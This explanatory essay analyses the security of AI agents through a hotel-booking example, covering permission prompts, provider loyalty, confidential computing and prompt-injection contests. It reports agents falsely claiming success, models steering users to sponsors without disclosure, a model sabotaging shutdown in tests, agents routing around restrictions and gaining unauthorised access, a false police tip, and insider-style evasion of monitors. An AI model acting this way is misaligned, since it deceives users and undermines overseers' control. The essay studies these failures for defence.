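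Another option is to ask users fewer questions, and to ask them where they matter. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers had mostly approved. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar reviewer at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Only about 7 percent of chats that use this reviewer are interrupted at all.

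Such reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping its instructions, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 percent, usually because it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. The agent can also raise questions itself. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4 percent of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. This helps when the agent is unsure, but a hijacked agent may have no doubts and so may not ask.

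Reducing the number of prompts is not enough on its own. Yan had some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but these participants let through about 60 percent of the unwanted actions, about one and a half times as many as the people who answered every prompt. Most of those actions went ahead because participants approved them when asked.

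Designers can limit the harm from mistaken approvals by making actions easier to undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems for coding agents in an environment that can undo a command. The paper's own approver receives both the command's text and a report of its effects, and the software rolls back whatever the approver blocks. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should also show whether an action is recoverable. A hotel agent could prefer rooms with free cancellation and hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, though nobody could recall a passport scan after a stranger had received it.

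The most direct remedy for false reports is for software outside the model to get confirmation from the system the agent acted on. After the agent reports a hotel booking, for example, the software could fetch the reservation from the hotel's server and show it beside the agent's message. If the server had no reservation, the user would find out before arriving at the hotel.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers suggestive evidence that agents make fewer false claims of success when users can check the state of the system. In simulated airline and retail customer service, agents announced success in 45 to 47 percent of the tasks they failed. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check, they did so in only 3 percent of failed tasks. The settings also differed in other ways, so Advani does not attribute the whole difference to checking.

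A second model that only reads the transcript is a weaker substitute. The judge models that Advani tested tended to take a confident closing message as proof of success, and they could hardly tell real successes from false ones, even with the full task specification. Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim in a report with the records of the work. Their detector scored 93 percent on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

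A receipt such as a reservation number proves that a room exists, but not that it was the best choice or that the user would have wanted her other booking cancelled. Plans and well-placed questions are better suited to those matters, so the remedies mostly complement one another.

### Is this only usability or honesty?

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still object to calling these problems security failures. Interface designers already study why people ignore prompts, and AI developers already test whether models are honest. If every misleading sentence from an agent counts as a security failure, security teams become responsible for the whole problem of making AI truthful, and they can no longer use the term to decide what to fix first. A user's inattention also seems to be a property of the user rather than the software.

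Defenders of the security label can answer that it changes what people measure. A usability team might count a quick click on "approve" as a success because the user finished her task without delay. A security team would plant a dangerous request among harmless ones and count how many people refuse it. Only the second test shows how little the approval step stops. Designers who treat the problem as one of security must also assume that someone will exploit the weakness deliberately, as the attackers in Li and colleagues' study did.

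Users' inattention does not excuse a system's failure to protect them either. By Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, a protection is badly designed if it works only when people read their hundredth prompt as carefully as their first.

The reply is most convincing for statements that act as safeguards: requests for permission, warnings, and reports of what the agent did. A false one disables the safeguard, much as a falsified audit log would, whether an attacker or a badly trained model produced it. The reply is less convincing for an agent's other statements. If the agent calls a hotel's breakfast excellent and it turns out to be poor, it is enough to call the statement wrong, because no safeguard has failed.

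### Which failures betray the user's reliance

On this view, the central case of a security failure is an agent falsely telling a user that it has booked a room. The user relies on the agent's account of its own action, so she doesn't look for another room. This is a security failure whether or not an attacker is involved.

The cancelled booking counts as a security failure if the agent never asked, or asked in a way that hid what she would lose. If it asked plainly and she agreed, she made an ordinary mistake. The same test applies to the medical appointment. She had reason to expect a message containing only her arrival time, so the agent betrays her trust if it sends more without showing her the text. If the agent displayed the full message as the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, her approval would be weak evidence that she accepted the disclosure.

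The stolen passport scan counts as a security failure whether the agent sent it without telling the user or persuaded her to agree. The steered booking counts when the agent presents the attacker's hotel as the best match for her request, because she relies on that explanation when she accepts the choice. A receipt would not reveal the steering, since the room is real.

An agent fails in the same way if it favours a hotel that pays the agent's provider but presents the recommendation as impartial. In this case, however, the remedies depend on the provider, which has the conflict of interest. The provider designs the prompts, decides which facts the plan mentions and runs the software that fetches the receipts.

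## Security against the company that provides the agent

Most remedies for false reports and careless approvals are software that the provider writes and runs. Some researchers, lawyers and privacy advocates therefore want the threat model to include the provider as a possible adversary. Its commercial interests, its staff or a court order could turn it against the user even if it is not malicious.

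A useful agent combines mail, calendars, health records and financial information that used to be kept separately. In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), an issue brief from Stanford University, Genasci Smith, Wu and King argue for stronger duties on providers. They point out that an agent with such broad access can infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. The user of the hotel agent may never have told it that she is ill, but a calendar entry and a pharmacy receipt could be enough for it to infer this, so her privacy is at risk even without an attack.

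The provider also has powers that no outsider has. It can change the agent's instructions for every user at once, without hiding text on a web page, and users cannot see which options the agent rejected. Users have to trust somebody, which is the usual reason for leaving the provider out of the threat model, but that does not mean they must trust one company with everything.

Users may worry about who can see their data (access) and whose interests the agent serves (loyalty). These worries are separate, because an agent that serves its user faithfully could still leave records that a court orders the provider to hand over, and one whose data nobody else can read could still favour hotels that pay the provider.

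### Who can see the data

A 2026 US case, *United States v. Heppner*, shows how courts may treat such records. A criminal defendant used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to prepare materials for his defence, and the court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the rule protecting lawyers' working papers covered them (Greenwood, 2026, *Loyal Agent Evals*). Greenwood reads the ruling narrowly, because another federal court protected AI-assisted materials that same year and the result might have differed if a lawyer had directed the work. That exception would rarely apply to people who ask an agent to sort their mail, since few of them do so on a lawyer's instructions.

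A user could reduce the provider's access by keeping her data somewhere else, such as in the personal data store that Schneier proposed mainly to protect integrity. Schneier argues that building AI and protecting data require different expertise, so separating the two lets each improve independently. The user could choose which AI models see which parts of her data, withdraw that permission, and check who has looked at what. Because the store would work with many models, she could also change providers and keep her history. The *Loyal Agents* project is building a working version of a related proposal, the Human Context Protocol, which connects assistants such as ChatGPT to separate memory managers.

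For the hotel task, the store might release only an arrival time, a budget and a payment method. This limits what data the provider receives, but not what it does with that data. It also helps less with broad tasks, because an agent has to read a whole mailbox to sort it.

### Agents built into operating systems

The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari argue that agents can undo this protection. In their talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, they say that operating systems used to be relatively neutral managers of a computer's resources, but that agents turn them into systems that pursue goals and that their makers ultimately control. One of their examples is Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a record of the user's activity on the computer.

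The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* explains that encryption does not keep messages private if an agent reads them before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Signal cannot fix this in its own code, because the operating system runs beneath the app. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Whittaker said the design threatens not only Signal but "the ability to develop safely at the application layer".

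The Freedom of the Press Foundation, writing about ChatGPT's access to Apple's iMessage, replies that the underlying problem is not new, because a contact could always take screenshots of a conversation and store them with any cloud company. That is a fair point about any single message, but someone has to decide to take a screenshot, whereas an agent may routinely read every conversation, including messages from people who never agreed to use it. Whittaker's argument is strongest against agents that send what they read to a provider's servers, and weaker against agents that work entirely on the user's device.

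### How confidential computing works

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the server can then read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data during this stage as well. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey its use for agents in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. For the hotel agent, it could work like this:

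1. The processor isolates the agent's code and data in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The server's operating system and the software that manages its virtual machines cannot read this area. Nvidia's H100 chip extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model.
2. The hardware measures the code it has loaded and produces a signed statement of what is running, on what kind of chip and with which security updates. This step is called remote attestation.
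3. The user's device checks that the statement is genuine and recent, and that the code is a version she has reason to trust.
4. If the checks succeed, her device releases the keys to her mailbox and calendar to the protected area. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The agent does its work there. Once it sends a message to the organiser or a payment to the hotel, that information has left the protected area and the hardware no longer guards it.

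The survey's main adversary is a malicious infrastructure operator, someone who controls the machines. The hardware can protect the user's requests and the agent's memory and passwords from this operator, and can prevent hidden changes to the running code. Computing directly on encrypted data would give stronger mathematical guarantees, but it is 100 to 10,000 times slower.

Despite the protection, an operator may still learn something from timing or may refuse to run the agent. Forough and colleagues also found no established framework that protects an agent from end to end, although several components seem ready for limited use.

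A system that protects users from the company operating its servers may not protect them from the agent's provider. If the provider rents its servers, the hardware can keep the cloud company from reading the user's mail, but the provider's own code could still copy the mail to the provider. To rule that out, an independent reviewer has to examine the code, and the user's device has to accept only the version that was reviewed. Forough and colleagues assume that the measured code is the code the user means to trust.

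As the survey explains, attestation can establish which code and model are running, but not whether their goals match what the user wants. If the provider's instructions told the agent to prefer hotels that pay a commission, the hardware would correctly confirm that those instructions were running unaltered. An auditor who read the instructions could object to them, but no one can read a preference trained into the model the way they can read instructions.

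### Tests of whether assistants favour sponsors

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of what it calls the agentic loyalty problem. A user asks for an item under $500, and her agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys it at $450 because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller, and the user may never learn about the lower price.

Loyalty can be stated in the same terms as output integrity. Let r be the user's request, u the text that sellers supply, p the provider's commercial arrangements and C(r, u, p) the agent's choice. If the agent is loyal in this respect, changing who pays the provider does not change what the agent picks, so C(r, u, p) = C(r, u, p′) for any two sets of arrangements p and p′.

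In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that suggested but did not require favouring sponsored airlines. They chose these airlines at random for each trial. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

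The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 percent of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6 percent of the time to users who seemed poorer. In another test, the user asked for a specific unsponsored flight. When models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98 percent. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's cost, duration or stopovers, so a check for factual accuracy would not have caught these behaviors.

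Instructions to serve only the customer helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on twelve models and found a better defence, which is for the user to ask for a neutral comparison table first. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from an average of 46.9 percent to 1 percent for the ten models that anyone can download, and from 53 percent to zero for two older OpenAI models.

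A table helps only if the user knows there is something to compare. In another test, Maier and colleagues instructed the models to promote payday lenders and had a user describe financial distress. The ten downloadable models promoted a lender in 95.8 percent of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in every trial.

In these experiments, many models followed a sponsor's cue at the user's expense, but this does not show that any provider gives its own agent such cues. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones. The rates depend on details of the test as well. In an early run by Maier and colleagues, the model judging the answers had too little room to finish its judgments, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was only 4.7 percent.

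Providers disclose some advertising, and users can see it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may show ads below its responses to some users of its Free and Go plans. Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within its AI search summaries. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the text it generates. An ad below an answer is different from a payment that changes the answer. However, an agent that completes a booking by itself may never show a page where an ad could appear, so its provider could be more tempted to sell influence over the choice itself.

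Ads can also reach an agent through its tools. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 open servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found evidence of advertising on 0.57 percent of the servers, and only 9.3 percent of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Tool operators, rather than the agents' providers, inserted at least half of the ads, but the agent's model determines whether the user sees the label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose marking each ad in a separate field, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

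An agent may favour its provider without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that had Claude Code write software in which models from five companies discuss a question and a "chairman" model sums up. Claude Code kept choosing Claude as the chairman. This is only an anecdote, but if training can produce such a habit, checking the provider's contracts and instructions would not reveal it.

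### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Since hardware cannot establish loyalty, some proposals would make it a legal obligation. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a similar duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, not on the software, which has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. They want Congress to begin with sectors such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist.

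Their proposal has four parts:

- Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests, for example by booking a dearer affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.
- They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use.
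- They would need her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Some critics would accept disclosure alone. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when agents work for a corporation. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. A user who learns that her agent earns commissions still cannot tell whether a commission affected a particular booking.

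The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a bill from US senator Mark Warner, would write such duties into law for agents that act for users on large online platforms. The June draft forbids an agent to benefit itself to the user's detriment or to act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It also bans using her data for advertising, and no contract or terms of service could waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce them and count each affected user as a separate violation.

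The draft prohibits benefits to the agent, which it defines as software, although the provider would collect any commission. But it also requires providers to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, which may close this gap. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm expects the duties to strain businesses that depend on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. Some users might prefer a free agent that earns commissions, and the ban on waivers could deny them that choice.

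In a report commissioned by the Loyal Agents project, Greenwood proposes putting specific duties into contracts without waiting for new law. He reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. His model contract turns that duty into testable behaviour, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation.

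Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini under this contract in 47 scenarios. A judging model passed it in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. Its failures included refusing requests that the contract allowed. It passed all three scenarios that tested whether a seller's payment influenced it, but three is far too few to show that an agent would stay loyal when its provider's instructions favour a sponsor.

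### Abuse detection and consumer law

Providers have a good reason to want access to what their agents do. Without it, they will struggle to stop customers from using the agents for fraud, or to notice when an agent misbehaves on its own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, investigators reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. Reconstructing those exchanges would have been very difficult without records of the agents' activity. Davis Wright Tremaine cites the incident as a reason to require records that others can audit.

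The need to detect abuse justifies giving the provider access to users' data for that purpose, but not using the same data for advertising. Detection may not require letting staff read everything. An abuse detector could run inside protected hardware and report only suspicious cases, and users could verify through attestation which detector was running. Such a detector would work best against known kinds of abuse. Investigating a new kind usually means reading material that no detector has flagged, so some conflict between privacy and oversight would remain.

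The objection to treating disloyalty as a security failure is harder to answer. Security engineers have no special skill in judging commissions, and a reference monitor cannot detect motives. Conflicts of interest also existed long before computers, and consumer law already addresses them. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect the credibility of an endorsement.

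Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing claims. Users can't see steering, and it usually costs each of them little, so few would sue. Someone has to discover the steering before any law can punish it, and security researchers are used to looking for hidden misbehaviour by whoever controls a system. They could test for steering by comparing an agent's choices with and without a commission. But in a real product only the provider can switch the commission off, so outside testers would need its cooperation or a legal right to demand it.

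Sceptics may also object that nobody can define loyalty precisely enough to enforce it. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* answers that if companies cannot ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This goes too far for low-stakes tasks. A user's best interests are hard to define, but a rule that no undisclosed payment may affect a recommendation is much easier to write, and it would cover the hotel that pays the provider.

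### The hotel failures with the provider in the threat model

On this view, the central failure is an agent favouring a hotel that pays the agent's provider. This is a failure even if the user gets an equally good room at the same price, because a payment she did not know about influenced a choice made on her behalf. The steering rule in *Designing Loyalty* would probably not cover that case, since her interests were not materially harmed, but the disclosure rule would.

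The provider may be able to read the calendar entry for the medical appointment and infer an illness from it, which is a problem of access even before the agent writes to anyone. Sending that detail to the organiser is a separate failure, and it is not disloyalty if the provider gains nothing from it. The theft of the passport scan is still an outsider's attack, although a copy on the provider's servers would give thieves another place to steal it from.

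The booking would count as a failure of security against the provider if the provider had sold the hotel its influence over the agent, but not if hidden text alone steered the booking. The cancelled booking and the false report would count only if they served the provider's interests, for instance if the agent cancelled a room at a competitor of one of the provider's partners. Warner's draft is broader because it also requires agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. An agent could breach that duty by cancelling a booking without asking or by reporting one that does not exist, even if its provider gained nothing.

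## Whether a security failure needs an attacker

Only two of the six hotel failures, the stolen passport scan and the steered booking, clearly involve an attacker. A definition of security that requires an attacker therefore excludes most of these failures.

A reference monitor blocks a prohibited action whatever caused it, so engineers can build one without deciding whether a security failure needs an attacker. They do have to decide this when they choose how to test the agent, which failures to report, and who should be responsible for them.

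### The US government's list of risks

The US government took the wider view in January 2026, in the request for information that Perplexity and Anthropic later answered. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerns agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, and it lists three kinds of risk from the models inside them:

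- attacks through data, such as indirect prompt injection or poisoned training material
- backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in a model
- models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity.

CAISI's examples of the last kind are models that pursue the wrong objectives and models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying a goal literally while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of unread emails might delete them.

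This list includes more causes of security failure but keeps the three classic security aims. The cancelled booking would count as a security failure because the user lost a record she relied on. The America First Policy Institute takes a similar view in a May 2026 policy brief, which names agent misbehaviour as a security challenge alongside poisoning and hijacking.

### Anthropic's three examples

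Anthropic went further in its March 2026 reply, arguing that NIST's existing guidance covers only two sources of harm to AI systems: outsiders who attack them and people who deliberately misuse them. Neither category includes an agent that works as designed, stays within its permissions and still does something harmful. Anthropic gave three examples of this.

In the first case, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a particular person. She means the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If she received 400 emails last month and has 300 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the agent deletes 680 emails instead of 20.

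In another example, an agent without access to email finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the remaining example, an agent barred from a company's personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and job offers in shared storage.

Anthropic compared these cases with the definition of an incident in NIST's incident response guide, which takes it from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Under that definition, an incident jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". According to Anthropic, the agent arguably has lawful authority, because it used calendar access that the user had granted. Anthropic also argued that the three aims describe the state of data, whereas the harm often lies in an action. In the salary case, the agent read only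 documents it was allowed to read.

Other NIST publications have similar gaps. All seven example incidents in the response guide begin with "an attacker". NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes failures caused by design flaws, and its guidance on misuse excludes accidents. A draft of its risk profile for generative AI included misaligned goals, but the final version dropped them. Anthropic considers each limit reasonable for the document that sets it, but together the limits leave no category for agents that cause harm without being compromised.

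The point about authority is stronger than the point about the three aims. Deleting emails is clearly a loss of availability. Saltzer and Schroeder count a release of information as unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, so the salaries were released without authorisation when they reached a system the company had tried to keep them from. The calendar message is harder to classify without knowing why the agent had no email access. If an administrator wanted to stop the agent from contacting people, the calendar was an unguarded channel that information flow control could have blocked.

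The law is also less tied to attackers than Anthropic's account suggests. The second branch of the 2014 Act covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, and does not mention lawful authority. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation counts accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a personal data breach if it results from a breach of security. An agent's actions could fall under either law even if no attacker was involved. But the laws depend on what counts as a security policy or a breach of security, so a definition is still needed.

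The email example has a different weakness. The agent took the request in its most natural sense, and a human assistant might well have deleted the same 680 messages. Calling this a security failure would make security teams responsible for every ambiguous sentence a user writes. A more reasonable criticism is that the software didn't show the user how many messages it would delete before deleting them.

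Anthropic accepts that no definition can decide such cases in advance, because the answer depends on the setting, the user's intent and the consequences. It asked NIST for a shared vocabulary precise enough to compare failures across systems.

Its discussion of memory offers a better argument for the wider view. An agent may save its own mistaken inference, or an attacker may plant the same falsehood in a document that the agent summarises. Either way, the agent treats the falsehood as settled and later acts on it. The cause makes no difference to a user whose agent wrongly believes that one hotel chain is the most reliable, but it matters to an investigator, because an attacker may have planted the same belief in thousands of other agents.

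### The agent as an insider

Companies already protect themselves against employees who abuse legitimate access. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argues that an agent can pose the same danger, which he calls a synthetic insider threat. He wrote the response for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks.

Such an agent has valid credentials, so defences against intruders don't stop it. It can collect data, passwords and influence through steps that each comply with the rules, and it has no colleagues who might notice a change in its manner. Mallah adds that the skill an agent needs to work in a complicated organisation would also let it understand the organisation's monitoring and stay below its thresholds. He would therefore treat a steady accumulation of credentials, stored data and knowledge as a warning sign, even if the agent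 has broken no rule.

Security has long covered insiders such as dishonest employees. This gives limited support to the view that a security failure needs no adversary, because a dishonest employee is one. An agent that hides from its monitor to pursue its own aim is also an adversary, so a definition that requires an adversary can cover this case as long as the adversary need not be human. The comparison with insiders does not show that an agent's honest mistake is a security failure.

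Mallah's evidence comes from structured tests, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. This shows that a model can resist control in an artificial setting, but it is much weaker evidence that agents secretly gather power inside companies.

### Reserving security for adversaries

The narrower view distinguishes security from safety and reliability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia and the security company Lakera AI, defines security as protection against adversarial compromise. To the classic aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability, it adds authenticity (parties are who they say they are) and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny an action). It uses safety as the broader term for preventing unacceptable harm, including harm from errors that seem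 harmless and involve no adversary.

One of their safety examples closely resembles the cancelled booking. A user asks an agent to plan her day efficiently, and it cancels her doctor's appointment and family events to improve a measure of productivity. By their definitions, this is a safety failure, not a security failure.

Ghosh and colleagues soon drop the distinction between security and safety. Their examples of threats to availability include agents stuck in endless loops, which can happen without an attacker. After listing ways that security and safety failures lead to each other, they say they will use the two terms interchangeably. This suggests that the distinction is easier to define than to apply to a whole agent, where a mistake in one component can create an opening for an attacker in another.

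Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University keep the division more consistently in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They study how agents behave under natural variation and accidental faults, and explicitly exclude attacks. They measure whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and limits the damage when it does. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

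Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score, R = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation), where severity runs from 0 to 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks, always with the worst severity, scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 4 percent of tasks with a severity of 0.25. Most people would much rather use the second agent. The researchers leave this score out of their overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

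That concern with rare disasters makes reliability similar to security, since security engineers also care more about the worst case than the average one. The two differ in how the worst case comes about.

### Why an attacker changes the arithmetic

If each attempt independently has a chance p of making an agent fail, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a failure, has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

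The same formula applies to accidents. If each task goes wrong 1 percent of the time, a user who gives the agent 100 tasks also has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Repetition alone therefore does not explain why attacks need separate treatment.

An attack differs from an accident in three ways. An attacker chooses which failure to pursue, so the one success in 100 attempts may be a stolen passport scan, whereas an accident is more likely to be something minor, such as a wrong date. An attacker can also learn from each failed attempt, so the chance of success may rise. And once an attack works, its inventor can reuse it on other people, against whom its chance of success may be far above 1 percent from the start.

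These differences affect what testers can conclude from a test. Suppose an agent makes no serious mistake on 300 tasks chosen at random from real user tasks. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate in ordinary use is below 1 percent. But they have learned very little about attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

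### What attackers achieve in practice

In January 2025, CAISI reported that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known agent-hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, those attacks succeeded far more often. A developer who had run only the old attacks would have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

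CAISI also repeated attacks several times, which raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. If the attempts had been independent, two would have been enough to reach about 82 percent. The average probably combined tasks on which an attack nearly always worked with tasks on which it rarely did. The simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, can therefore overestimate the success rate of an attacker who repeats the same text, although it underestimates that of an attacker who adapts.

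Attackers who can reuse effective attacks are far more dangerous than the average success rate suggests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 30 percent of the time. But when the researchers ran a subset of the contest's attacks, ten queries were enough to make most models violate nearly every policy tested.

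*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with AI developers and government institutes, including CAISI. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, attackers had to use a fake marketing email to make the agent mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

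Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across several families of models and in 21 of the scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't run out of weaknesses to exploit during the contest. The group's success rate didn't rise either, perhaps because newcomers and new scenarios offset what individuals had learned.

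Dziemian and colleagues warn that these rates do not measure how often attacks happen or succeed in daily life. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker would need to discover. But they had only one turn to manipulate the agent. The models are also well behind current ones. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

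Defences have the same problem as models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, though the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

This evidence justifies testing against adversaries separately from testing for mistakes, but it does not show that only adversaries cause security failures. A hospital checks for fire risks and infection risks separately, even though both are part of patient safety.

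### Failures that no attacker caused

Several recent incidents look like security failures, except that they had no attacker. Replit's programming agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues cite both as reliability failures. If an intruder had deleted the database, the owner would have lost the same records, and people would call it a security incident.

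Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026 while pursuing the goal of a test. There was no human attacker and, by OpenAI's account, no malicious intent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

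In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone in the area. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

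The false tip fits the category that Anthropic had described in March. The agent had permission to use the page, nobody had prohibited this particular act, and no reasonable person would have approved the result. In the link-shortening cases, by contrast, the agent met a limit and found a way around it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in the report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

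The usual argument for treating accidents separately is weaker when an agent is persistent. An ordinary accident doesn't respond to the defences in place, but an agent that keeps trying other routes after a refusal tests them repeatedly, much as an attacker does, and may learn from each attempt. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds when each has probability p, can then apply within a single task.

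Whether there was an attacker also depends on whose system one considers. From the point of view of the company running Claude, there was none. For the owner of the server, however, Claude was an outside party that exploited a flaw to gain unauthorised access, and the owner's security team would respond as it would to a human intruder.

These reports do not establish how common such failures are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK AI Security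 Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task, and it is unusual for a model to be instructed to break into systems.

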